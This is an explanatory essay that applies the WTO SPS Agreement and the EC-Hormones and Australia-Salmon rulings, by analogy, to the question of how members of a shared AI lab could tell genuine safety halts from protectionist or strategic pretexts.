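# Could the WTO's food-safety rules tell genuine AI safety halts from pretexts?

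## What the SPS Agreement requires, and why a shared AI lab might need something like it

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the treaties that govern trade between most states. One of them, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), or SPS Agreement, has been in force since 1 January 1995 and sets the conditions under which a government may restrict imports to protect health. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, "phytosanitary" to plant health. The agreement covers the laws, bans, tests and procedures (SPS measures) that governments use to guard against pests, diseases and unsafe food. Such measures can also keep out competitors, so a government that wants to shield its farmers from cheaper imports has an incentive to call the imports dangerous.

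A shared AI lab, meaning a frontier AI project that several states own and govern together, would face a similar difficulty. Suppose its founding treaty allows any member to order a halt, a decision that stops all or part of the training, testing or deployment of an AI system. Members would want this power, because a state that sees signs of a dangerous model should not have to win a vote before the work stops. But a member could also order a protectionist halt, to stop the project while its own companies finish a competing product, or a strategic one, to let a national programme catch up or to win a concession elsewhere. Both kinds of halt are pretextual, because the member cites safety while pursuing another aim.

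A false safety claim would do more harm in a shared AI lab than in trade, because a halt stops the work for every owner, while an import ban closes only one country's market. But suspicion can also do harm, since a member who is accused of sabotage after an honest warning may keep quiet the next time.

Proposals for joint AI projects are often modeled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would go further and give one jointly run body the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. But as of October 2026, no shared lab with a halt clause of the kind described here appears to exist, even as a detailed proposal, so any lessons for one from the trade rules rest on analogy.

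### The trade problem behind the agreement

The older trade rules date from 1947, when governments concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Tariffs fell sharply over the following decades, which exposed the remaining barriers. Victor (2000), in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, describes how governments in many cases replaced tariffs with other protective measures. He cites an estimate that non-tariff barriers affected half of American food imports in 1966 and nearly 90 percent in 1986.

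The GATT had few ways to counter this. Article XX(b) let governments depart from the normal rules where human, animal or plant health required it, but described this exception only briefly. Panels might have clarified it, but they were weak because any member could block the adoption of their reports. A separate code on technical standards followed in 1979, but joining was optional and enforcement was poor.

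A simple ban on discrimination could not have solved the problem either. According to *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Prévost, 2003), a training module for trade lawyers, negotiators realised that a rule may treat domestic and foreign goods identically and still protect domestic producers. Their more immediate worry was that governments, which were opening up trade in farm goods in the same round of talks, could easily use health rules to take back what they had just conceded. On its topic page, *Sanitary and phytosanitary measures*, the WTO states the resulting problem as two questions: how can a country ensure that its consumers get food that is safe by the standards it considers appropriate, and how can it ensure that strict rules do not become an excuse for protecting domestic producers?

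Prévost explains in a later article, *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application*, that the negotiators chose science as the test because they regarded it as a neutral and universal yardstick that could take the politics out of the decision. In her account, adjudicators use science as a proxy for good faith, looking at whether a measure has a scientific basis so that they can avoid the delicate task of accusing a government of bad faith. She also shows that protectionism is only part of the problem. After Lithuania allowed a Taiwanese representative office to open in its capital, China put up customs barriers against Lithuanian food and farm products. Lithuania is a small exporter, and no Chinese industry needed protection from it. The aim was political pressure, which makes the barriers the trade equivalent of a strategic halt.

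### The tests in order

An invented case shows how the rules fit together. Norland bans all honey from Sudria, saying it may carry spores of a bacterial disease that kills bee larvae and may contain residues of an antibiotic that Sudrian beekeepers use. Norland's own beekeepers have complained about cheap Sudrian honey for years.

The agreement applies because the ban affects trade and aims to protect animals from a disease and people from a contaminant in food. In Prévost's reading, adjudicators would probably infer that aim from the ban's wording, design and effect. If they relied on Norland's stated intentions, Norland could escape the rules by denying that the ban had anything to do with health.

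**The right to protect (Article 2.1).** Norland needs nobody's permission, because WTO members have the right to take measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they respect the rest of the agreement. Under the GATT, a government had to justify a discriminatory health measure as an exception. The SPS Agreement reversed this, so a measure stands until another member shows that it breaks a rule.

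**Scientific basis (Article 2.2).** Norland may apply the ban only to the extent necessary to protect health. The ban must rest on scientific principles, and Norland may not maintain it without "sufficient scientific evidence". Adjudicators read "sufficient" as requiring a rational or objective relationship between the measure and the evidence. Studies showing that the spores survive in honey and then infect hives would help Norland meet this test, but a petition from its beekeepers would not.

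**No discrimination or disguised restriction (Article 2.3).** Norland may not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where identical or similar conditions prevail, including between itself and other countries. Nor may it use the ban as a disguised restriction on trade, meaning one presented as health protection that in fact serves to keep imports out. If the bee disease is already common in Norland, and honey from infected districts moves freely around the country, the government would need to justify treating imported honey differently. Sudria may also point to how Norland treats products other than honey, because the SPS Agreement compares risks, and quite different goods can carry the same disease. Most trade rules against discrimination instead compare goods that compete with each other.

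**International standards (Article 3).** The relevant standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food, the International Office of Epizootics (now the World Organisation for Animal Health) for animals, and the bodies working under the International Plant Protection Convention for plants. Suppose Codex has set a maximum residue for the antibiotic. If Norland adopts this limit exactly, adjudicators presume that its measure is lawful, although Sudria can still try to prove otherwise. Norland may also base its measure on parts of the standard, but without that presumption. Or it may choose a stricter rule and allow no residue at all, but it then needs a risk assessment to support that choice. Governments have used this freedom widely. Writing after the first three disputes, Victor found that international standards had remarkably little impact on national policy, and that the agreement's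 main effect was to spread the use of risk assessment.

**Risk assessment (Articles 5.1 and 5.2).** Every measure must be based on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Paragraph 4 of Annex A gives two definitions of risk assessment, and Norland's two reasons fall under different ones.

For pests and diseases, a risk assessment must evaluate the "likelihood of entry, establishment or spread" within the importing country, and the possible biological and economic consequences. It must do this "according to" the measures the country might apply. Norland must therefore name the bee disease and describe the damage it could do. It must then estimate the probability that spores arrive in honey, reach a hive and take hold, and how far a ban, heat treatment or laboratory testing would each reduce that probability. Showing that infection is possible is not enough, because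 adjudicators read "likelihood" as probability.

For food, the SPS Agreement defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential for adverse effects on human or animal health" from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed. Norland must identify the harm that the antibiotic can do to people who eat it in honey, then evaluate the potential for that harm. The word "potential" sets a lower bar than "likelihood", and the definition does not mention economic consequences. Prévost thinks the drafters probably wanted to ask less of governments where human health is at stake.

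In both kinds of assessment, the risk must be identifiable and not just the theoretical doubt that science can never remove. The assessment must also address the specific danger in dispute, so a general paper on antibiotics in farming would not be enough in a dispute over honey. Norland does not have to quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum, and it may use an assessment by another government or an international body if this fits its own situation. Article 5.2 requires the assessor to take into account factors including the available scientific evidence, production methods, inspection and testing, the prevalence of the disease and local ecological conditions. Because inspection is on the list, if Sudria's inspectors routinely miss contaminated batches, this is part of the risk.

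**The appropriate level of protection.** Once a real risk exists, Norland decides how much of it to accept, and it may choose to accept none. Annex A calls this the appropriate level of protection and defines it as the level the government deems appropriate. Article 5.4 encourages governments to keep the effects on trade small when they choose the level, but does not oblige them to. A government must determine its level clearly enough for others to test the measure against it. If it does not, a panel may infer the level from the measure. This matters for AI because states differ widely in how much risk they will accept, and under this approach each state can set its own tolerance for a danger once evidence shows that the danger exists.

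**Consistency (Article 5.5).** A government may choose its level of protection, but it must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences between the levels it chooses in comparable situations if those differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Suppose Norland demands zero risk from Sudrian honey but admits used beehives that carry the same spores. Norland may have a good reason, since used hives might be much easier to disinfect, so the difference alone does not prove a violation. Without such a reason, it is a warning sign, and adjudicators look for several of these together.

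**The least restrictive measure (Article 5.6).** Even if Norland's aim is justified, its ban may restrict trade more than necessary. To win on this point, Sudria must show that another measure is reasonably available, achieves Norland's chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. Heat treatment that kills most of the spores would fail if Norland has chosen zero risk, and a test that costs more than the honey is worth may not count as reasonably available. But a total ban is hard to defend if a cheap test can reliably identify infected batches.

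**Provisional measures (Article 5.7).** Governments sometimes have to act before anyone can carry out an adequate assessment. Suppose that the antibiotic is new and that nobody has studied its effects in people. Norland may then ban the honey provisionally under four conditions, all of which it must meet:

- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the ban rests on the pertinent information that is available, for instance the measures of other countries;
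- Norland seeks the additional information that a more objective assessment needs;
- Norland reviews the ban within a reasonable period of time.

Evidence is insufficient here when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. This is different from scientific uncertainty, some of which remains even after a very good assessment. The agreement sets no fixed deadline for the review. How long is reasonable depends partly on how hard the missing information is to obtain, so a provisional ban can lawfully last for years. For a shared AI lab, the duty to keep seeking information may be the most useful part of the article, since a member with a pretext has little interest in studies that could end its halt.

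### Who has to prove what, and who decides

Sudria can begin without a lawsuit. Under Article 5.8 it may ask Norland to explain the reasons for the ban, and Norland must answer. It can also raise the matter in the SPS Committee, where all WTO members meet and many such disagreements end.

If the dispute goes further, a panel of three people hears it. Sudria, as the complainant, must first make a *prima facie* case, which means enough evidence and argument to establish its claim if Norland offers no answer. In practice, Sudria only needs to raise a presumption that no evidence supports the ban, not prove that none exists anywhere. If Norland failed to produce any studies when asked, that would strongly indicate that there are none. Once Sudria has made its case, the burden of proof shifts to Norland, which must rebut the case or lose. On scientific questions, the panel should take advice from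 experts it chooses in consultation with both sides.

The losing side in a dispute can appeal to the Appellate Body, the standing tribunal whose rulings largely established how the SPS rules are interpreted. But the United States has blocked new appointments to it since 2017, and since 2019 it has had too few members to hear a case. As Prévost noted in her later article, a government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the panel's report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Careful rules are of limited use to a complainant whose win can be blocked this way, so the founders of a shared lab would have to decide who judges whether a halt is genuine before they decided much else.

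Most of the tests don't consider motive. Norland's beekeepers may well have wanted the ban for their own reasons, but it would probably still survive if Norland had a sound assessment and a consistent policy, and no milder alternative existed. An honest ban can also fail. Prévost points out that governments often respond to sincere public fears about new food technologies with no protectionist plan, and a ban of that sort fails if no scientific assessment supports it. She also doubts that science is as neutral a standard as the negotiators hoped. Risk assessors fill gaps in knowledge with assumptions, models and extrapolations, and the same data can support more than one valid conclusion. Much therefore depends on the standard of review, which is how closely adjudicators re-examine a government's scientific judgement. If they defer too readily, pretexts with thin scientific support will pass,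 but if they redo the science themselves, they take over the regulator's job and governments become unwilling to comply. Both dangers would probably be greater in AI, because methods for assessing its most serious risks are much newer than those for food.

### Precaution and AI in the legal literature

No published work appears to apply the SPS tests to AI halts. The nearest legal writing is about precaution in general, which Article 5.7 reflects in trade law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They argue that this principle, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

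Their argument concerns the duty to act, but a shared lab would also need a way to check the reasons of a member that has acted. WTO law also supports the precautionary principle less firmly. In its first SPS ruling, the Appellate Body doubted whether precaution had become a general principle outside environmental law and left the question open, but it held that precaution cannot override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. Under similar rules, a member that halted a shared lab could not simply cite the size of the possible catastrophe. It would have to either base the halt on a risk assessment or make the halt provisional and investigate the risk.

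## EC–Hormones (1998): a lasting ban must rest on an assessment of the specific risk

The first SPS dispute to reach the WTO's Appellate Body was over Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the United States and Canada challenged. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body rejected the suggestion that Europe had meant to shield its own farmers. It still found the ban unlawful, because no assessment of the specific risk supported it.

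### The ban and the complaints

Hormones make cattle gain weight faster. Sandford (1999), in *Hormonal Imbalance?*, traces the ban on this use to the 1970s, when evidence appeared that veal from illegally treated calves had disturbed the hormones of some European teenagers. In 1980 the ministers of the European Communities (EC), as the European Union was then called in trade matters, promised a ban to restore confidence in beef. Their first directive, in 1981, let member states keep allowing five hormones for growth until scientists had examined the effects. A 1988 directive ended that option, and a 1996 directive replaced the earlier rules but kept the ban.

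Six hormones were in dispute. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. The ban covered European beef as well as imports, but vets could still use certain hormones to treat sick animals or manage breeding.

The United States first raised the matter under the GATT and wanted a group of technical experts to examine the science. The EC asked for an ordinary panel instead, arguing that the ban regulated a production method, which the 1979 code on technical standards barely covered. Neither procedure began, and in 1989 the United States retaliated with higher duties on some European goods.

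The SPS Agreement gave the complainants a much stronger case. Three panelists heard the American and Canadian cases together and ruled against the EC in August 1997 on three counts: it had not based the ban on a risk assessment, it had set arbitrarily different levels of protection for comparable risks, and it had departed from Codex standards without justification. The Appellate Body reversed the second and third findings but upheld the first, which was enough to put the ban in violation of the Agreement.

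The EC made its task harder by telling the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7, which covers provisional measures. It therefore had to defend the ban as a lasting measure that met the full test of Article 5.1.

### What "based on" means

Article 5.1 requires members to base their measures on a risk assessment. The panel had read this duty as partly procedural, so the EC had to show that its institutions actually took an assessment into account when they adopted the ban or later. The panel found no evidence that they had, and noted that the directives' preambles mentioned none of the studies the EC was now citing.

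The Appellate Body rejected the reading that "based on" requires proof that officials considered a risk assessment. Officials may consider a study and then disregard it, so such proof is weak evidence that the measure rests on the study. Requiring it could also exclude sound evidence that officials had not considered, especially for the many health measures that governments adopted before the SPS Agreement existed. The Appellate Body read "based on" as an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, which an outsider can observe regardless of what the officials had in mind.

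The panel had also compared the studies' conclusions with the conclusion implied by the ban and required the two to match. The Appellate Body found the comparison useful but the standard too strict. It held that the assessment's results must "sufficiently warrant", that is, reasonably support, the measure, and called this a rational relationship.

As Gruszczynski points out in *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation*, a government may therefore defend its measure with evidence that appears only during the panel proceedings. This is fair to a regulator who acted sensibly but kept poor records. But a member that halted a shared AI lab for commercial reasons would also pass this test if it later found a study that supported the halt.

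### Why the studies did not support the ban

The EC submitted plenty of scientific evidence, including reports by expert committees that had looked directly at growth hormones in meat. These were the 1982 Lamming Report, which scientists wrote for the EC, and the 1988 and 1989 reports of the joint expert committee on food additives of the UN's food and health agencies. The panel accepted that these reports appeared to meet the minimum requirements of a risk assessment. But the reports concluded that the hormones they covered, which did not include MGA, were safe for promoting growth, in most cases on the assumption that farmers followed good veterinary practice.

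Other material did point to a danger. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had published monographs in 1987 on the potential of these and related hormones to cause cancer, and individual scientists had written articles and opinions to similar effect. The Appellate Body agreed that this work showed a general risk of cancer. But the work covered whole categories of hormones, or the disputed hormones in general. It did not evaluate the residues left in meat when farmers use the hormones to fatten cattle, or comparable amounts. The SPS Agreement defines a food risk by what is present in the food, so these studies were relevant but too general. The assessments that did address the specific risk had found no danger.

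A member that halted a shared AI lab would have the same difficulty if it relied on papers about the dangers of advanced AI in general. It would need evidence about the system it wanted to stop, such as tests of that model or a close predecessor under the conditions the lab planned to use it in.

The EC had even less evidence on MGA. It argued that MGA mimics progesterone, so studies of progesterone and similar hormones should count. But it had no study showing how closely MGA resembles them or what its residues do to people who eat the meat. The United States and Canada said they had assessed MGA themselves, but they declined to submit the assessments because the material was confidential and belonged to companies. The EC protested that the panel had condoned this refusal. The Appellate Body still upheld the finding that there was no risk assessment for MGA, so the complainants won on this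 hormone while withholding the most relevant data. A shared AI lab could hardly let complainants win this way, since the members that want the work to continue may also be the ones that hold the test results.

The EC's best support came from Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel. He said that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases were related to oestrogens from all sources outside the body, including eggs and plants. He estimated that one case would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens as prescribed. In a footnote, the Appellate Body calculated that this could affect up to 371 of the 371 million people then living in the European Union. That calculation applies a rate for women to the whole population, so Dr Lucier's estimate implies about half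 as many.

The Appellate Body objected to the estimate because Dr Lucier had not derived it from studies, conducted by him or under his supervision, that focused on hormone residues in meat, not because it was small. A single dissenting opinion of this kind did not outweigh studies that had examined those residues and reached the opposite conclusion.

### What the ruling left to regulators

The panel had dismissed Dr Lucier's one-in-a-million estimate as a statistical range of "0 to 1 in a million, not a scientifically identified risk", and had read "potential" in the definition of a food risk assessment to mean probability. The Appellate Body replied that "potential" refers to possibility, and that the SPS Agreement does not require an assessor to establish a minimum magnitude of risk. The EC could have based a ban on Dr Lucier's estimate if he had drawn it from research on residues.

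The ruling also widened the range of dangers that a risk assessment can cover. The studies had found the hormones safe if used correctly, but the EC argued that some farmers would misuse them and that inspectors would struggle to catch those farmers. The panel had excluded this argument on principle because it regarded misuse as an economic and social matter that belonged to risk management, the political stage at which a government decides what to do about a risk. The Appellate Body observed that the SPS Agreement never uses the term "risk management" and that Article 5.2 includes inspection and testing among its factors. It said an assessment should cover danger in "the real world where people live and work and die" as well as in a laboratory.

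The EC won this argument but lost on the facts, because it had not assessed the risk of misuse. A committee of the European Parliament had looked into abuse of hormones in the 1980s, but the EC never gave the panel the studies and evidence behind the committee's report. A paper from a 1995 conference offered a framework for analysing such problems but did not investigate any that had occurred at Europe's borders or in the exporting countries. The Appellate Body called the paper at best the beginning of an assessment. Misuse by outsiders is among the main dangers people cite for AI, and under this approach it could justify a halt, provided somebody had examined how likely the misuse was and how well the lab's safeguards would address it.

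Governments may also rely on a minority scientific opinion. An assessment can set out both mainstream and dissenting views, and the Appellate Body accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". It added that relying on a minority view is especially unlikely to count against a measure when the risk is life-threatening and seems imminent. This matters for AI because qualified researchers disagree about how serious the worst risks are, and requiring a scientific majority might prevent any halt until it was too late.

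The Appellate Body did not explain who counts as qualified or respected. Gruszczynski reports a warning by the law professor Alan Sykes that a government can always find a dissenter, so if any dissenter will do, the duty to assess risks becomes a minor procedural hurdle. The treatment of Dr Lucier suggests that a dissenter's credentials are not enough, since nobody questioned his and his opinion still failed because no specific research supported it.

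### Precaution

The EC also invoked the precautionary principle, which it considered a rule of customary international law or at least a general principle of law. It argued that governments could act before all scientists agreed on whether a risk existed or how large it was. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" and not a principle, and Canada called it an emerging principle of law.

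The Appellate Body left that question open. It found that Article 5.7 reflects precaution, as does each government's right to choose a level of protection above international standards. But the SPS Agreement does not include precaution as a ground for excusing measures that break its other rules, so precaution could not justify the EC's ban.

The precautionary principle does affect how panels should judge whether the scientific evidence for a measure is sufficient. They should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where harm to human health may be irreversible, for instance where people may die. This can reduce the amount of evidence a government needs, but it helped the EC little, even in a case about cancer, because the EC had almost no evidence on the specific risk. A WTO member worried about an AI catastrophe could expect the same treatment. The judges would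 require less evidence because the harm could not be undone, but that evidence would still have to concern the system in question.

### How closely a panel may look

The EC complained that the panel had replaced Europe's view of the science with its own. It wanted panels to accept any reasonable scientific judgement, and pointed to the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, which governs duties on goods that exporters sell abroad at unfairly low prices. Under that treaty, if national authorities have established the facts properly and evaluated them without bias, a panel must accept their evaluation even if it would have reached a different conclusion.

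The Appellate Body refused to apply this rule to health measures, because governments had written it for anti-dumping cases only. Extending it would have changed the balance between the powers they had given to the WTO and those they had kept. The SPS Agreement has no rule on this point, so the general rule applied. That rule, in Article 11 of the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Understanding*, calls for "an objective assessment of the facts". A panel should not investigate the matter afresh (*de novo* review), because it is poorly suited to doing so, but it cannot simply defer to the national authorities, because then it would not be assessing the facts.

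The formula leaves the panel a lot of room between the extremes, as the rest of the ruling shows. An error about the evidence breaches Article 11 only if it is so egregious that it calls the panel's good faith into question, as when a panel deliberately ignores or distorts evidence. This panel thought that Dr Lucier's one-in-a-million figure applied to all the oestrogen in treated meat, when he meant only the small part that comes from growth promotion. It also misreported what its experts had said about whether farmers would abuse hormones more under a ban or under controlled use. Neither error was serious enough to breach Article 11. Because so few errors of this kind can be corrected on appeal, the choice of judges and scientific advisers for a shared AI lab would probably matter more than the exact wording of the standard of review.

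### Too strict or too lenient?

Critics have attacked the ruling from both sides. Gruszczynski, who defends much of it, thinks the demand for specific evidence goes too far when risks are low. A government may choose to accept no risk, not even one in a million. But if it cannot extrapolate from general studies, it may have no way to prove that such a small risk exists, and its right to choose becomes "illusory". The demand may also remove much of the freedom the ruling gave governments to rely on minority scientific opinion, because dissenting scientists often have only suggestive evidence.

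Dr Lucier's figures support this objection, because no survey of cancer patients could pick out one extra case among 110,000. But the Appellate Body did not forbid extrapolation as such. An assessor could measure the residues in meat and combine the results with evidence on how cancer risk changes with dose, and the EC submitted no such work that pointed to a danger. The objection is stronger for new technologies, where the data for such a calculation may not exist yet. Governments then have to turn to Article 5.7, which the EC chose not to use.

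Sandford makes the opposite complaint, that the ruling favoured the right to restrict trade too heavily and weakened the role of objective science. The panel had kept the scientific assessment of a risk apart from the political choice of what to do about it, and in his view the Appellate Body blurred that distinction. On the day of the report, the European Commission, the EC's executive, called the passage about the real world a victory for European consumers, because regulators could now take their legitimate health concerns into account. It conceded in the same statement that the studies had not focused on residues in meat.

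The Commission's reading was generous, because the Appellate Body never held that public anxiety could replace evidence. It was discussing misuse and weak inspection, which can make people ill whether or not anyone fears them. Gruszczynski reads the agreement as allowing non-scientific considerations to supplement an assessment but not to outweigh its scientific findings.

Sandford is more persuasive about what the ruling left undecided. Both the panel and the Appellate Body declined to rule under Article 2.2 on whether sufficient scientific evidence supported the ban. The EC could therefore argue that its only fault was failing to provide an assessment, and that it was free to provide one now. It announced that it would keep the ban while it studied each hormone. It asked for about four years, and an arbitrator allowed 15 months. According to Sandford, the stated aim of the new assessments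 was to find a justification for the ban. He expected the EC to succeed, and thought that only a second dispute, over whether the new evidence was sufficient, would decide who had won.

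## Australia–Salmon (1998): inconsistent caution as a sign of protectionism

Europe lost the hormones dispute, but the Appellate Body did not find that Europe had acted to protect its farmers. Nine months later, in *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998), the Appellate Body held that Australia's ban on fresh Canadian salmon was a disguised restriction on trade. Much of the evidence was that Australia admitted herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk of disease.

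### The ban and the two reports

Australia did not restrict salmon imports until 1975, when it banned salmon products that had not been treated in a way likely to keep diseases out. Heat-treated salmon could still enter, but fresh, chilled and frozen salmon could not. The panel that first heard the case noted in its report, *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998), that the ban originally served mainly to protect trout for anglers, and potentially a future salmon industry. Commercial production began in Tasmania in 1986–87, and Australian output grew from about 20 tons that year to nearly 6,200 tons in 1994–95. When Canada complained in October 1995, the ban was therefore protecting an industry that had not existed when the ban was introduced.

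Australia did have reasons for caution. It is an island free of many pests and diseases, and it told the panel that it exports 80 percent of its farm output. It listed 24 disease agents that Canadian salmon might carry, none of them a concern for human health. It conceded that an outbreak might be unlikely, but argued that the consequences would be unacceptable. People often make the same argument about the worst risks from AI.

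In May 1995 Australian officials drafted a risk analysis of wild, ocean-caught adult Pacific salmon, which made up more than half of Canada's exports of uncooked salmon. They recommended admitting the fish, without heads, gills or guts, under certain conditions. In their final report in December 1996 they recommended keeping the import ban, and the Director of Quarantine kept it.

### Why "some" evaluation of likelihood was not enough

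Because the dispute was about fish diseases, Australia had to meet the SPS Agreement's definition of a risk assessment for pests and diseases. The Appellate Body split this definition into three requirements. The assessment must identify the diseases and their possible consequences, evaluate how likely both are, and evaluate that likelihood under each measure the government might apply.

Australia's final report identified the diseases and their consequences well enough, but its treatment of likelihood was weaker. The panel noticed this but assumed, without deciding, that addressing some elements of probability was adequate. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the definition of a risk assessment requires "the evaluation of the likelihood", not just some evaluation of it.

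The two Australian reports show the practical difference. Rodgers, one of the panel's scientific advisers, explained that in the draft the officials had evaluated the data and concluded that the risk was negligible, while recognising that nobody could quantify it overall. In the final report they gave more weight to what they did not know, and sometimes stated only that harm was possible. The Appellate Body accepted that officials may express likelihood in words instead of numbers, but held that gaps in knowledge do not excuse a government from evaluating how likely the harm is.

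The officials also failed to compare the alternatives properly. For each disease, they discussed ways to reduce the risk, such as product testing, certification and limits on where the fish could go. They then listed five policy options, from heat treatment to removing the guts, but did not assess how far each would reduce the total risk. For the other kinds of Canadian salmon, Australia had carried out no assessment. The ban therefore breached Article 5.1.

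A safety report on a shared AI lab could easily fail in the same way. If it only listed ways a model might escape control or help someone build a weapon, it would meet only the requirement to identify the danger. The halting member would also have to judge how likely each outcome was, and how much tighter access or closer monitoring would reduce that likelihood compared with a full halt. The judgement need not be numerical, but a member that could say only that a catastrophe was possible would fail.

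### Comparing salmon with bait

A ban without a risk assessment lacks support, but the government may have been careless rather than protectionist. Inconsistency can be better evidence of a pretext. To prove a violation of Article 5.5, which addresses inconsistency, a complainant must show separately that comparable situations receive different levels of protection, that the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable, and that the measure results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

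Australia argued that two situations are comparable only if they involve both similar diseases and similar consequences. The Appellate Body held that either is enough, and that the situations need only one disease in common. Canada had pointed, for example, to a strain of the bacterium *Aeromonas salmonicida* that Australian officials described as "one of the most serious threats to Australian fish". Canada said that herring, cod, haddock, eel and plaice can also carry it, yet Australia let importers bring in these fish uncooked for people to eat. Australia also admitted whole frozen herring for use as bait, and live ornamental fish.

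The panel then looked for a reason to treat salmon more strictly, such as a higher risk. The evidence suggested that bait herring and ornamental fish were riskier than salmon. Anglers put bait straight into the water and ornamental fish arrive alive, while imported salmon fillets mostly end up in kitchens. The panel found the difference in protection arbitrary or unjustifiable for these two products, and the Appellate Body agreed.

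Australia objected that the panel should have counted every disease Australia was worried about, including those nobody had yet found in Pacific salmon. The Appellate Body replied that the panel had considered some of these, and that if it had counted them all against salmon, it would logically have had to count undetected diseases against herring and ornamental fish too. In a dispute about AI, the same reasoning would let a member worry about dangers that no test has yet revealed, but not count them against the shared model while ignoring them in similar models that it allows.

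To decide whether the ban was a disguised restriction, the panel relied on three "warning signals" and three additional factors. The Appellate Body reviewed each one.

| Evidence | Role in the panel's reasoning | Appellate Body's view |
|---|---|---|
| The difference in protection was arbitrary or unjustifiable | Warning signal | Accepted as a signal, not as proof |
| The difference was large: a ban on salmon, but tolerance for bait and ornamental fish | Warning signal | Accepted as a separate signal |
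| The ban had no proper risk assessment behind it | Warning signal | Accepted as a "strong indication" that the ban was not really about health |
| Australia discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Additional factor | Rejected, because it repeated the point about arbitrary differences |
| Officials reversed their draft recommendation without explaining why | Additional factor | Accepted together with the other evidence |
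| Australia might control the movement of salmon within its own territory less strictly | Additional factor | Accepted, but with little weight |

The most revealing item is the reversal, which the panel suggested "might well have been inspired by domestic pressures" to protect the salmon industry from imports. Australia objected that the panel was speculating about lobbying and that no rule obliges a government to follow a draft. The Appellate Body agreed that governments have no such duty, but held that a substantial, unexplained reversal could count alongside other evidence. It also considered Australia's reasons for introducing the ban in 1975 irrelevant. A government can introduce a ban for genuine reasons and keep it for other reasons, so in a shared AI lab the decision to extend a halt would need as much scrutiny as the decision to begin one.

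### Why Europe escaped the same finding

The complainants in the hormones dispute had also relied on Article 5.5. They compared Europe's ban on growth hormones in cattle with its treatment of carbadox and olaquindox, two growth-promoting antimicrobial drugs that farmers could mix into piglets' feed. The panel's experts confirmed that carbadox damages genes, and a report by the UN agencies' joint committee on food additives described it as a carcinogen. Europe nevertheless set no limit on residues of the two drugs in pork, yet allowed no residues of growth hormones in beef.

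The EC argued that the drugs came only in ready-mixed feed with fixed doses, that no alternative had the same effect, and that almost no residue reached consumers. The panel's experts answered that the hormones also came in fixed doses and that some residue always remains. One of them named a readily available alternative. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the difference in protection was unjustifiable.

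The Appellate Body rejected the panel's other comparison, between added hormones and those that occur naturally in foods such as eggs and broccoli. Treating them alike would have required Europe to ban or limit ordinary foods, which the Appellate Body thought absurd. It also saw good reasons to let vets use hormones. Vets treat sick animals only occasionally and under detailed controls, whereas farmers promoting growth give hormones to whole herds for most of the animals' lives.

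The panel had also found a disguised restriction. It cited the size of the gap between beef and pork, along with signs of an economic motive. European institutions had wanted to reduce a beef surplus, and before the ban European farmers had used the hormones much less than their North American competitors. The Appellate Body reversed this finding. Documents from the time showed deep public anxiety about cancer and black-market veterinary drugs. Some member states had allowed the hormones and others had not, so Europe needed a common rule to create a single market in beef. The EC also stressed that the ban applied to its own farmers.

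The two rulings are difficult to reconcile on the warning signals alone, because Europe's ban had all three: an unjustifiable difference, a large gap and no adequate risk assessment. The cases differ in the other evidence. Europe could document a long public debate that made its stated aim believable, and its ban imposed costs on its own farmers. Australian officials had changed their advice without explanation, and the ban on imports cost Australian salmon farmers nothing.

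Neither ruling required proof of private intent. When Australia complained that the findings rested on motive, the panel replied that it had only weighed the evidence and arguments under the relevant rules. But calling a restriction "disguised" is a claim about its purpose, and the adjudicators inferred that purpose from whether the government's conduct fitted its stated aim. This method seems workable for AI halts, where a member is unlikely to admit that it wants to slow a rival. Its partners could ask whether it tolerates the same danger elsewhere, including in its own national programme, and whether it changed its assessment without new evidence.

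The method can also backfire. If an unexplained reversal counts against a government, cautious officials may stop writing candid drafts or attach a plausible explanation to every change. A shared AI lab could reduce this problem by requiring its safety evaluators to keep their drafts and record why they changed their conclusions.

### The test of a less restrictive alternative

A halt can also go further than its stated purpose requires. Under Article 5.6, which deals with this problem in trade, the complainant must identify an alternative that is reasonably available, achieves the government's chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. The government's measure stands if the alternative fails any of these conditions.

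The panel had found a breach, but it had compared the alternatives with Australia's heat-treatment requirement instead of the ban on uncooked fish, which Canada was challenging. The Appellate Body therefore reversed the finding and tried to apply the test itself.

The Appellate Body first had to establish how much protection Australia wanted. A total ban aims at zero risk from imports, but Australia had described its level of protection as "very conservative", aimed at "very low levels" of risk rather than zero. The panel had presumed that a measure provides at least as much protection as the government considers appropriate, so it asked whether the alternatives protected as well as the existing measure. The Appellate Body rejected this approach because the level of protection is an objective and the measure is only an instrument for reaching it. If adjudicators inferred the objective from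 the measure, they would be assuming that every measure achieves its aim. A government could then defend any total ban by arguing that no milder measure eliminates the risk.

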